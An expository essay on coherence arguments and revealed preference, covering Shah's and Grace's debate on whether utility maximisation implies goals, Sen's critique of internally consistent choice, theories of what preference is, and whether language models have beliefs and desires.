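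Shah gives three examples of systems that maximise a utility function of this kind: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. None of them seems to have a goal. Nobody can money-pump them in any meaningful sense either, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

He objects to inferring that a system has a goal from its intelligence, or from the fact that a utility function fits it. He still thinks that people may well build AI systems that have goals, and that a system with an explicit utility function written into it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

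### Restricting utility to outcomes

The obvious response is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as which route the system ends up with and how much money it has left. The circular trades then count as a loss again. This restriction can sometimes also reveal inconsistency in the planner that works from a stored list. After the toll is abolished, that planner still chooses B, which takes 38 minutes, over A, which takes 30. If roadworks then reverse the two times, it chooses B again. In terms of minutes and money, it has chosen 38 minutes over 30 and then 30 over 38, which violates WARP. The planner with the formula chooses the 30-minute road both times.

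Both planners were consistent if we judge their choices by road name. The stored list fails only because we left the road out of the description of the outcome. A driver who loves the view from B could reasonably take B both times.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, argues that there is no neutral way to decide what belongs in the description of an outcome. If outcomes are snapshots of the world, they can't represent many ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot would show whether they had succeeded. If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction applies.

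Another problem with snapshots is that the world is never in exactly the same state twice. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has, strictly speaking, faced two different choices. We would normally call this person inconsistent because we don't think a one-second delay matters, but no theorem rules out caring about it.

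Ngo adds that here too, any behaviour is consistent with indifference between all outcomes, and that if we don't know a system's beliefs, any finite series of actions makes sense given some strange set of beliefs. The second problem also affects attempts to infer an AI system's reward function from its behaviour. Ngo thinks that a substantial claim would have to say that advanced systems will be coherent about the features of the world that humans consider important, given reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. He thinks the mathematics no longer supports the claim once it includes such vague terms. He has since said he doubts that his two definitions of coherence are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

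This is less of a problem for experiments than for arguments about AI in general. In a forced-choice test, the researcher writes down the options and can present them repeatedly, so the results can be inconsistent, as long as everyone accepts the researcher's view of which differences matter. Andrews, for example, counts it as a violation if a model's answers change when the same problem is worded differently. Treating the wording as irrelevant seems right for shopping problems, but it is still an assumption about what the options are.

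Another suggestion is to observe *counterfactual behaviour*, meaning what a system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Reversing the travel times was a small experiment of this kind. Without it, the restriction to minutes and money would not have revealed the stored list. But counterfactual behaviour doesn't answer Shah's argument without a restriction like that one, because his construction starts from a policy that already specifies what the system does after every possible history.

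### Counting the length of the explanation

Another response is to accept that a utility function fits every system and ask whether it is a good way to predict what the system will do. According to Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser of expected utility. A program could predict the twitching robot's behaviour by just printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and selected the one the robot makes would be much longer and no more accurate.

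This deals well with Shah's construction. His utility function contains a full description of the policy, so it can't be a shorter way of describing it. By contrast, predicting a chess program's moves one by one would require an enormous table of positions, but someone who knows the rules and assumes that the program is trying to win can predict many of its moves, even in positions that nobody has seen before.

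Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many of his relatives think of their laptops as pursuing goals, and that this may be the best model they have, but that they needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. This objection is strong against the looser version but weaker against the version about the shortest program, which depends somewhat on the programming language but not on how much the observer knows. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so in practice we can only compare programs that somebody has written. Some formal measures of goal-directedness make similar comparisons.

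In an online comment, Lucius Bushnaq says that the less coherently and intelligently a system acts, the longer the utility function one needs to model it as making decisions. He adds that the theorems never require a system to represent its preferences explicitly.

However, simplicity does not eliminate every rival. "Take the first open road in the alphabet" is a very short rule, and we can restate it as "maximise earliness in the alphabet". The two descriptions are about equally long and make the same predictions, so we have no reason to prefer either. Describing a system as having a goal becomes useful when it reaches the same outcome by different means as its circumstances change. The planner with the formula does this to a small extent when the toll changes. But if the toll was always 5 in the record, the stored list would explain the record equally well and would probably be shorter.

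### Whether pressure towards coherence produces goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence doesn't exclude any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. In her view, whether a system is coherent depends on what it actually wants and believes, and a utility function that fits its actions doesn't show that it is coherent.

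Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. Some utility function fits these actions, perhaps one that values agreeing to things. But if the program favours better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program may then have a reason to change, its developers may want to fix it, or a more coherent competitor may do better.

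Grace expects such repairs to be modest. A system that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about riding dolphins or making one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself and more steadily pursue whatever it already favoured, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. She thinks this process would rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

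The argument is plausible for a system that already has something like preferences. Grace says that it doesn't obviously apply to a system that only tends to behave in certain ways, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, given that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. So an observer can't use the argument to infer from consistent choices that a system has a goal. At most, it is a reason to expect weak or conflicting goals to become stronger over time.

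It also depends on preferences being something more than behaviour. Grace defends this by comparing two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other cannot agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving the same way, but different things are going on inside them, and the second car will probably drive off later. The comparison works because we know what a disagreement between two people is, but it is harder to say what would count as one inside a program. Grace suggests in a footnote that an internal feature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An observer applying that test again has to decide what counts as an outcome.

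Other critics question whether incoherent systems are exploitable. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones worse than some available alternative) unless it can be modelled as maximising expected utility. He denies that any theorem proves this, and in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) he reviews the results that people usually cite for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit expected utility, but doesn't cover what happens to agents whose preferences don't. Arguments from guaranteed losses on bets, like de Finetti's, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

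Thornley is particularly interested in agents that cannot rank every pair of options. Suppose a planner ranks A with a toll of 5 above A with a toll of 6, but has no ranking between either of these and the scenic route C. If it holds a booking for A at 5, it might swap that for C and then swap C for A at 6, ending up with something worse than it had. It can avoid this by never taking an option it ranks below one it has already turned down, so after giving up A at 5, it will refuse A at 6.

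This planner would fail a consistency test. It may take C over A at 5 in one sequence of offers and A at 6 over C in another. No single ranking fits both choices, because that ranking would have to put A at 6 at least as high as A at 5. Yet nobody can use these gaps in its ranking to leave it with a worse booking than one it gave up. Thornley's argument therefore weakens the case for expecting capable systems to pass such tests. A complete ranking may be a simpler way to avoid losses than a rule that requires the planner to remember every option it has refused, but that is a claim about which systems are easier to build, and it doesn't follow from a theorem. The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs the argument from exploitation to expected utility in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and similarly concludes that it fails.

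A system whose utility depends on its actions can be useful, unlike the ones in Shah's examples. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program modelled on a trader that cares only about profit. The program gets a utility of 1 for copying the trader's move when that move is a legal trade, and a utility of 1 for not trading when the trader would do something illegal. It is a perfectly coherent maximiser and earns as much as the trader whenever the law allows, but it will not break the law for profit.

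The post recommends dropping the argument from coherence and asking directly which systems are easier to train, which companies will want to deploy, and which will win in competition. Training may well favour systems that care about results. For example, a trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

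## Sen's objection that choices alone cannot be called consistent

A system can pass a consistency test without having an aim, and Amartya Sen argued that a chooser with a perfectly steady aim can fail one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) calls the idea of internally consistent choice "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as an objective, a value or a norm.

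The argument starts from a difference between choices and statements. "The road is open" and "the road is not open" contradict each other no matter who says them or why. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, points out that choosing x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} need not conflict in this way. Someone can perform both acts. They conflict only if we add a premise about the chooser, for example that she cares only about getting the tastiest thing available.

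Sen objects to using axioms such as WARP as requirements of rationality that an observer can apply to anyone, knowing nothing about what they want. He does not dispute the theorems that derive a ranking from such axioms. In a companion essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (1995), he answers yes, but accepts that there are still practical reasons for using the axioms. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into social choices meets a few modest conditions, and the formal part of the 1993 paper extends his theorem without requiring society's choices to be internally consistent.

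### Apples, cake and tea

A dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one:

c({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}

c({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

She takes apple 1 from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, so she breaks alpha, and therefore WARP, though not beta.

Another of Sen's choosers always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, works out how often this rule breaks alpha. If five slices are numbered from smallest to largest, the chooser takes slice 1 from the first two, slice 2 from the first three, slice 3 from the first four and slice 4 from all five. Each time the menu grows, the chooser takes a slice they rejected from the previous menu. An observer who didn't know the rule might think the chooser was indecisive.

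In the third example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home. This too breaks alpha, because the person chooses to stay at home when given the longer menu but rejects that option on the shorter one.

All three are cases of menu dependence, but the reasons differ. The dinner guest follows a norm against taking the last apple. The cake eater has a positional aim, one defined by an option's place among the others. The person invited to tea learns a good deal about the host when the menu includes cocaine. Sen calls this the *epistemic value* of the menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak after hearing that frog's legs and snails are also available.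 The customer reasons that only good restaurants serve such things and that a good restaurant can cook a steak.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate information from the other two sources by asking whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. We can for "not having tea with drug users", but not for "not taking the last apple" or "taking the second-largest slice". The person invited to tea has fixed tastes and incomplete information, and the menu changes only the information.

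Ordinary decision theory can therefore handle the tea example. Suppose tea in respectable company is worth 2, tea with a cocaine user is worth −5 and staying at home is worth 0. If the guest thinks there is a 10% chance that the host uses cocaine, accepting is worth 1.3 on average and the guest goes. Once the host has offered cocaine, accepting is worth −5 and the guest stays at home, even though the values of the three outcomes are the same as before.

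Baccelli doubts that this example violates alpha, because the guest's choices depend on the order of the invitations. If the host offers cocaine one week and only tea the next, the guest will stay at home both times. He suggests recording people's choices only after they have learned everything they can from the menus, and then the violation disappears. This seems right for people, who remember last week's offer, but a language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation may never reach that point.

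Gekker compares the guest's rule to everyday reasoning. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we take the conclusion back if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, extra premises never cancel a conclusion. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence began to develop *nonmonotonic* logics, in which extra premises can do so. "Accept if there is tea, but stay at home if there is tea and cocaine" is a sensible rule of this kind, although in classical logic it would require the guest both to go and to stay when there is tea and cocaine.

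### The second-quickest planner

Suppose a city wants its quickest road kept clear for ambulances. Its route planner finds the quickest open road and sends drivers down the next quickest. It ignores tolls. With A taking 30 minutes, B 38 and C 45, it chooses as follows:

c({A, B, C}) = {B}, c({A, B}) = {B}, c({B, C}) = {C}, c({A, C}) = {C}

The planner chooses B when all three roads are open but rejects B when only B and C are open. This violates alpha and WARP, so no single ranking of the roads fits its choices. But its aim is the same whichever roads are open, and anyone who knows its rule can predict what it will do when a new road opens.

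If Sen is right, a system can have an aim without choosing consistently. A system that fails a consistency test may be confused, or it may be pursuing something the tester left out of the description of the options.

An observer who tested the planner only on pairs of roads would wrongly conclude that it likes slow roads. It takes C over B, C over A and B over A, which gives a transitive ranking with the slowest road at the top. Testing more pairs would not correct the mistake, because the second-quickest of two roads is always the slower one. The observer can detect the error only when the planner chooses from three roads and takes B instead of C. Forced-choice tests that always show two options have the same limitation.

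### Putting the menu into the option

One reply to Sen is to include the menu in the description of each option, so that "B while A is open" and "B while A is closed" count as different options. No behaviour can then violate WARP, as with the redescriptions discussed earlier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find that alpha and Richter's congruence axiom also hold trivially.

Sen had anticipated this way of defining options. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, quotes him as saying that such options would be "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency".

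The menu may not contain everything that matters to the chooser. Jullien imagines a guest who won't take the last apple from a plate but accepts it if the host hands it to him. He refuses it when a drunken guest holds it out and shouts "to hell with good manners". The menu is the same each time, an apple or nothing. Gekker reports a version of the tea example by the economist Kaushik Basu, in which the host repeats the invitation to tea while taking a packet of cocaine out of a bag. The guest, who accepted the first time, may now refuse, although the host has offered only tea both times. As Basu observes, such a person doesn't have a well-defined choice function, because the menu alone doesn't determine what they choose.

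### Taking the best of what a norm allows

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and change what it means for a ranking to fit. They represent a norm as a set N of pairs (S, x), where each pair says that the norm forbids taking x from menu S. The options in S that the norm does not forbid form the *admissible set* A(S), which must never be empty. Choices are *norm-conditionally rationalizable* if there is a preference relation ≽ such that, for every menu S,

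x ∈ c(S) exactly when x ∈ A(S) and x ≽ y for every y ∈ A(S)

The chooser takes the best option the norm allows. At the dinner table, N contains only one pair, which forbids taking apple 1 when it is the last one. We can't infer whether the guest likes apples from her taking nothing from that basket, since she had no other admissible option. When she takes an apple from the basket of two, she reveals that she ranks it above taking nothing.

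For the route planner, the norm forbids the quickest road on each menu. The admissible sets are {B, C} when all three roads are open, {B} when A and B are open, and {C} when C is open with either A or B. The planner has more than one admissible road only when all three are open, and it then chooses B over C. This ranks the quicker of the two first, whereas the test on pairs ranked the slower one first. The choices don't show where A ranks, because A is never admissible. The norm also needs an exception for days when only one road is open, because otherwise no road would be admissible.

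Alpha and WARP can now fail on the original menus. If the ranking is complete and transitive, they still hold for choices from the admissible sets. Bossert and Suzumura identify exactly which axiom is needed for this. They adapt Richter's congruence axiom, counting x as directly revealed as good as y only if the chooser took x from a menu on which the norm allowed y. The axiom then reads:

if x ∈ A(S), and x is directly or indirectly revealed as good as every y ∈ A(S), then x ∈ c(S)

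They prove that, given the norm, a complete and transitive ranking fits the choices exactly when this axiom holds. A version of the axiom that uses only direct comparisons guarantees a relation that fits the choices but may contain cycles. An intermediate version rules out any cycle that includes a strict preference. With no norm, the theory reduces to the standard one.

The definition doesn't specify where the norm comes from, and Bossert and Suzumura require only that it leave something admissible on every menu. An observer could therefore invent a norm after seeing the choices, one that forbids everything the chooser didn't take. Every admissible option would then be a chosen one, and a relation that is indifferent between all options would fit the choices. Because any choice function can be rationalized under some norm in this way, the theory is testable only if we have independent evidence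 of the norm, such as the city's instructions about ambulances.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the theory also requires the chooser never to break the norm. Someone who hasn't eaten a mango for five years might take the last one but politely leave the last pear. Similarly, a planner might leave the quickest road to ambulances unless the detour adds more than ten minutes. When only A and C are open, it would take A, because C is 15 minutes slower. This choice violates the plain norm against taking the quickest road. We could write the exception into N, but N would then describe what the planner does rather than the norm the city laid down.

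In an earlier proposal by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, the person choosing cake rules out the best option, if there is a single best one, and takes the best of what remains. This rule also fits the planner that picks the second-quickest plan. Bossert and Suzumura find it too narrow for other questions of manners. If a basket contains one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples has no reason to leave the apple for others, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

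### Deciding which differences between menus matter

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a more general framework. Taking x from menu S and taking x from menu T count as the same option if and only if they do not differ in the features that the chooser cares about. Formally, each x has an equivalence relation on the menus that contain it, and each new option consists of x together with one of the resulting classes of menus.

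This is the standard theory if no difference between menus matters. If every difference matters, each redescribed option includes its whole menu, so no choices can violate the axioms. The interesting cases lie between these extremes. If the original choices satisfy alpha, WARP or congruence, the redescribed choices provably satisfy the same axiom. The converse fails, because the redescribed choices can satisfy all three axioms even when the original choices violate alpha, the weakest.

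For the second-quickest planner, the relevant feature is whether a road is the quickest one open. Including that feature in the description turns the three roads into four options: A as the quickest, B as the quickest, B behind a quicker road, and C behind a quicker road. A single ranking now fits all the planner's choices, with B behind a quicker road at the top, C behind a quicker road next, and the two quickest-road options at the bottom. The axioms still rule out some choices under this description. For example, the planner would break alpha if it took B from all three roads but A from {A, B}.

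The planner that accepts detours of up to ten minutes also fits the framework, which does not require it to obey the norm every time. Its ranking, from best to worst, is B when a quicker road is available, A when A is the quickest, C, and B when B is the quickest.

The same method works for information if two menus count as equivalent for an option whenever the chooser associates that option with the same uncertain prospect on both menus. Bossert and Suzumura's *Rationality, External Norms and the Epistemic Value of Menus* (2008) takes a similar approach, redescribing options as uncertain prospects. In the tea example, the axioms then apply to prospects such as "tea with someone who probably doesn't use cocaine".

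Baccelli's redescription of the cake is even simpler. If we label the slices by rank, the chooser takes the second-largest from every menu of two or more, which satisfies alpha. The second-quickest planner likewise always takes the second-quickest road. Every pair of roads becomes the same menu, {quickest, second-quickest}, so the planner must choose the same way from each pair. A planner that took the second-quickest of three roads but the quickest of two would break alpha, so alpha also rules out some choices under this description. But we lose any information about the roads themselves, since the ranking is now over places in an order.

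Baccelli draws a more cautious conclusion from this than Sen does. He thinks coherent choices may always satisfy alpha under some description that matches how the chooser sees the options, even if we can't know that description in advance. If he is right, having an aim does bring a kind of consistency, though it may not show up when the options are described as the tester lists them.

### What the observer has to know first

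Bossert and Suzumura hope for a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the theory of rationalizable choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that neither their own framework nor Bossert and Suzumura's answers Sen's main point. To decide which menus are equivalent, we must already know that the guest cares about manners, and which manners. Someone who knew only what she took from each basket could not construct the right description. Starting from preferences instead of choices doesn't help, because we can't say whether preferences are transitive until we have specified the options being compared.

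Baccelli makes the same point by imagining a twin of the polite dinner guest. The twin makes the same choices and has the same beliefs, but doesn't care about manners and simply wants an apple. The guest's choices make sense and the twin's don't, but because the two differ only in what they want, we can't tell from their choices which of them is coherent. So defenders of purely internal consistency can save alpha from Sen's examples by redescribing the options, but to do so they need the knowledge of preferences that they had hoped to do without.

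The problem remains if we treat the axioms as predictions about behaviour and not as standards of rationality. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a violation means that the options aren't described as the chooser sees them, or that the chooser is inconsistent about options so described, or both, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Basu suggests that the importance of Sen's examples then depends on how common such cases are, and guesses that they are not marginal in political economy.

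Bhattacharyya and colleagues think an observer can never be certain that someone is incoherent, because a chooser might care about any number of things. They also reject the view that every violation must have a hidden concern behind it. The observer can say at most that the choices are incoherent if the description of the options is correct and complete.

Further tests can still make one description more credible than another. Suppose the city opens road D, which takes 25 minutes. An observer who has guessed that the planner picks the second-quickest road will predict that it now takes A, which it has never taken before. An observer who includes the whole menu in the description of every option cannot predict what it will do. And if the city gives ambulances a separate lane, a planner that avoided the quickest road only to keep it clear for them should start using it, while one built to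 pick the second-quickest road will continue to do so.

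## Whether preference is choice itself or something behind it

Sen (1973) objected to revealed preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. He argued that people often choose from duty or by following a rule, so even perfectly consistent choices may not show what they prefer.

Suppose a trustee invests an orphan's inheritance. She puts her own money into risky new companies, but for the child she always buys the safest bond available. Her choices for the child satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), and the ranking that fits them puts safety first. That ranking reflects what she thinks a trustee owes a child, so an observer who inferred her own attitude to risk from it would be wrong.

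Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he won't take it himself. Someone who only saw him choose his own seat might conclude that he prefers less comfortable chairs.

People also have to choose before they have made up their minds. Sen discusses Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. He calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and *maximal* if nothing on the menu is better. When the ass cannot compare the haystacks, both are maximal and neither is optimal. It would still be sensible for the ass to eat one of them, but an observer who inferred a ranking from that choice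 would be wrong, because the ass hasn't ranked the haystacks.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen separates two ways of caring about other people. *Sympathy* is when another person's welfare affects one's own, and *commitment* is when someone acts for others or for a principle without expecting to be better off. If hearing about torture makes you ill, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

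Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, one that is only a feeling and one that moves people to act. He notes that sympathy is less of a problem for the standard theory than commitment is. An economist can treat the other person's welfare as one more thing that makes the chooser better off. A committed person may knowingly choose something worse for her than another available option, so her choices no longer show what is good for her.

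Sen's main illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 20. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence from 2 years to none if the other stays silent, and from 20 years to 10 if the other confesses. Two prisoners who act only to shorten their own sentences will both confess and serve 10 years each.

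Now suppose each prisoner follows a rule against informing on a partner, and expects the other to do the same. Both stay silent and each serve 2 years. If their choices reveal their preferences, each apparently prefers two years in prison to going free. They may still care only about their own sentences, although we could avoid this odd result by supposing that they care about the total time served, which is 4 years if both stay silent and 20 if one confesses. Sen argues that people can get more of what they actually want if they all behave as if they wanted something else.

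Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, their welfare, what they think they should do, and what they actually choose. He proposed adding *metarankings*, which rank whole preference rankings. A smoker who wishes she didn't enjoy cigarettes ranks smoking above not smoking, but her metaranking places that ranking below one that puts not smoking first.

Daniel Hausman agrees that one ranking can't do all four jobs, but he would still say that the silent prisoner prefers to stay silent. He defines a preference as a *total comparative evaluation*, which takes into account everything that matters to the chooser, including duty. On this definition, people who act from commitment may choose against their own welfare, but they still choose what they prefer. This is a convenient way to use the word, and Sen's warning still applies to anyone who wants to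 infer a system's interests from its choices. The definition also assumes that the chooser makes an evaluation, and some economists think economics doesn't need that assumption.

### Preference as a pattern in choice

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the behaviourist view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that in standard economics, saying that someone prefers x to y means that she would choose x over y. A utility function summarises the pattern in her choices. Because the theory is not about the brain, brain scans cannot refute it. If two theories predict the same choices in every situation, an economist has no reason to care which of them describes the chooser's thoughts.

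This view is attractive because anyone can check a claim about preferences by looking at choices, and the same check works for a shopper, a company or a computer program. It also avoids much speculation about what goes on inside people.

Mistakes are the main difficulty for the view that preference is choice itself. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors don't prefer looking left for its own sake, and they don't want to be hit by a car. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that a standard model can treat the error as a constraint, so that looking right was not effectively one of the visitor's options. But to know that, an economist has to know something about what the visitor noticed or had in mind.

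Johanna Thoma accepts this, but argues in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) that it does less damage to the theory than critics suppose. Choices depend on beliefs, so an economist may need to refer to a person's beliefs to say which options she is choosing between. Once the options are correctly described, her preferences can still be patterns in her choices among them. Thoma therefore calls for only a limited mentalism, in which beliefs help describe the options but preference itself remains behavioural. This seems a good defence of economic practice, though it gives up the hope of studying preference without any psychology, a hope that Sen's examples of apples and cake had already made doubtful.

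On this view, the route planner prefers B to A in the same literal sense that a shopper prefers tea to coffee. The planner that chooses roads alphabetically also prefers whichever road it picks. Whether the planner with the formula and the planner with the stored list have the same preferences depends on whether we include their choices at other tolls. A behaviourist can accept all this because it implies nothing about whether the planner is better off when it gets what it prefers. Gul and Pesendorfer don't claim that people's choices make them happy, either.

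### Preference as a state that causes choice

In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mentalist view that behaviourists confuse preferences with the evidence for them. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories need them, and they don't think an electron is just the track it leaves in a detector. Economists' best theories of choice likewise refer to preferences and beliefs, and Dietrich and List see no reason to treat these differently from other things that scientists cannot observe directly.

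A state behind the choices can also explain them without the circularity that bothered Samuelson. For example, a mentalist who knows that one of the two planners stores a weight for the toll and the other stores a list can predict which will switch roads when the toll falls.

One objection is that there may be no single state to find. In Guala's example, a man who refuses pepperoni pizza has one preference with three mechanisms behind it. Dietrich and List can reply that a preference is a higher-level state that different mechanisms can realise, just as two calculators with different circuits can both add. They don't identify preferences with brain processes, and they reject the view, held by some neuroeconomists, that explanations in terms of the brain should replace explanations in terms of the mind.

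It makes sense to speak of one preference behind several mechanisms if they depend on something in common. Suppose a man believes pizza once made him ill, and his gut feeling, his reasoning and his habit all lead him to avoid it. If he learns that the pizza never made him ill and all three change, it makes sense to attribute them to one preference. If only his reasoning changes, the case for a single preference is weaker. An engineer can run this kind of test on a program by altering a stored value and seeing which choices change.

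Mentalists will disagree about whether the route planner has preferences, because they disagree about what kind of state a preference is. If any inner cause of a choice counts as a preference, the planner's stored weight and totals are enough. For Hausman, though, preferences are evaluations that take in everything that matters to the chooser and can change in response to reasons. It's hard to see how anything could matter to the planner. It also doesn't respond to reasons, since it will keep adding the minutes to twice the toll even if a driver objects that route B floods every winter.

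Some philosophers think desire also requires feeling. The *hedonic theory* of desire holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without conscious experience would have no desires. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object in *AI Wellbeing* that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty, wanting to do what it requires but taking no pleasure in it. Sen's committed person is much like this. Eric Schwitzgebel is less strict about belief. He counts a system with the right behaviour and thought processes but no experience as a borderline case of a believer.

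### Preference as the best interpretation of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

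Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. He imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing of a speaker's language and must work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time. In Davidson's view, whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about the speaker's beliefs is all there is to know about them.

The strongest reason to accept interpretationism is that it fits how we know about one another. We decide that a neighbour wants to sell her house because she has called an agent and repainted the door, and we'd be right even if her brain worked quite differently from ours. Interpretationism also handles mistakes better than behaviourism does. The tourist who mistakenly looks left before crossing still wants to cross safely, because that desire, together with a habit learned at home, makes the best sense of the rest of the tourist's behaviour.

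The usual objection to ascribing beliefs and desires by interpreting behaviour is that it is too easy. We could say that a thermometer wants to display the temperature and believes that it is 20 degrees. *AI Wellbeing* explains Dennett's answer, which is that a system has beliefs and desires only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and this isn't true of a thermometer.

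The same answer counts against the route planner having preferences. "It adds the minutes to twice the toll and picks the lowest total" predicts every choice, including the tie at a toll of 4. "It wants to get drivers there quickly and cheaply" is vaguer and adds nothing for someone who knows the formula. A driver who doesn't know it may find the second description more useful, but then Shah's objection about his relatives and their laptops applies. Dennett thinks there is a continuous range from thermostats to people, with no point at which real belief begins, so he could place the planner near the bottom. Davidson held that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes the planner.

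### Applying the theories to language models

Language models do produce language, and nobody can predict their answers from a formula as short as the planner's. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), consider whether such models have beliefs, desires and intentions under interpretationism. On the rival view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own.

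Bibliotechnism can explain how even new text produced by a program can be meaningful. Suppose a simple program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another drawn at random from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", may be a sentence nobody has ever written. It is false, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from things people meant.

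Reference is harder to explain when a model makes up a new name for a new thing. No earlier text uses that name for that thing, so the name cannot have inherited its reference. If the model has intentions, the explanation is easy, because the model meant the name to refer to the thing. Lederman and Mahowald therefore find some evidence that language models have attitudes, provided that interpretationism is true. They stress that on this view very simple creatures may also have attitudes, without being conscious or intelligent. Their evidence mostly concerns what a model means by a word, and intending to name something is very different from having a lasting preference between plans.

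Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), divide the problem into two questions. The first is whether language models have internal representations of the world, and they argue that the evidence for this is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained *probes*, separate programs designed to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

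A probe might find information that the model never uses. To check, researchers can edit the model's internal activity so that it encodes a different Othello board, and see whether the next move changes to fit that board. Goldstein and Levinstein take such experiments to show that the representations help cause the outputs. Memorised games don't explain the results well, because a model trained without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves played equally well after that move.

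These findings concern something like belief. Othello-GPT represents where the pieces are, but that doesn't amount to a desire to win, and it learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. To show that a model has a desire, researchers would need to find a representation of some outcome that leads the model to bring that outcome about.

That is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's second question, which is whether models have stable dispositions to act. They don't think the lack of a body is a serious obstacle, since people do a great deal by writing, and some models now control robots. They cite experiments in which models played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already been the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for a smaller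 share as responder if it had already been the proposer.

Coding agents are more impressive evidence because they break a job into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes a function has a bug and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein urge caution because a user sets the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

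The first reason, that the system's tasks come from someone else, seems the weakest, because an employee's tasks do too and she may still want to finish them. The patchwork is more troubling, because interpretationists need a reasonably unified set of desires to ascribe.

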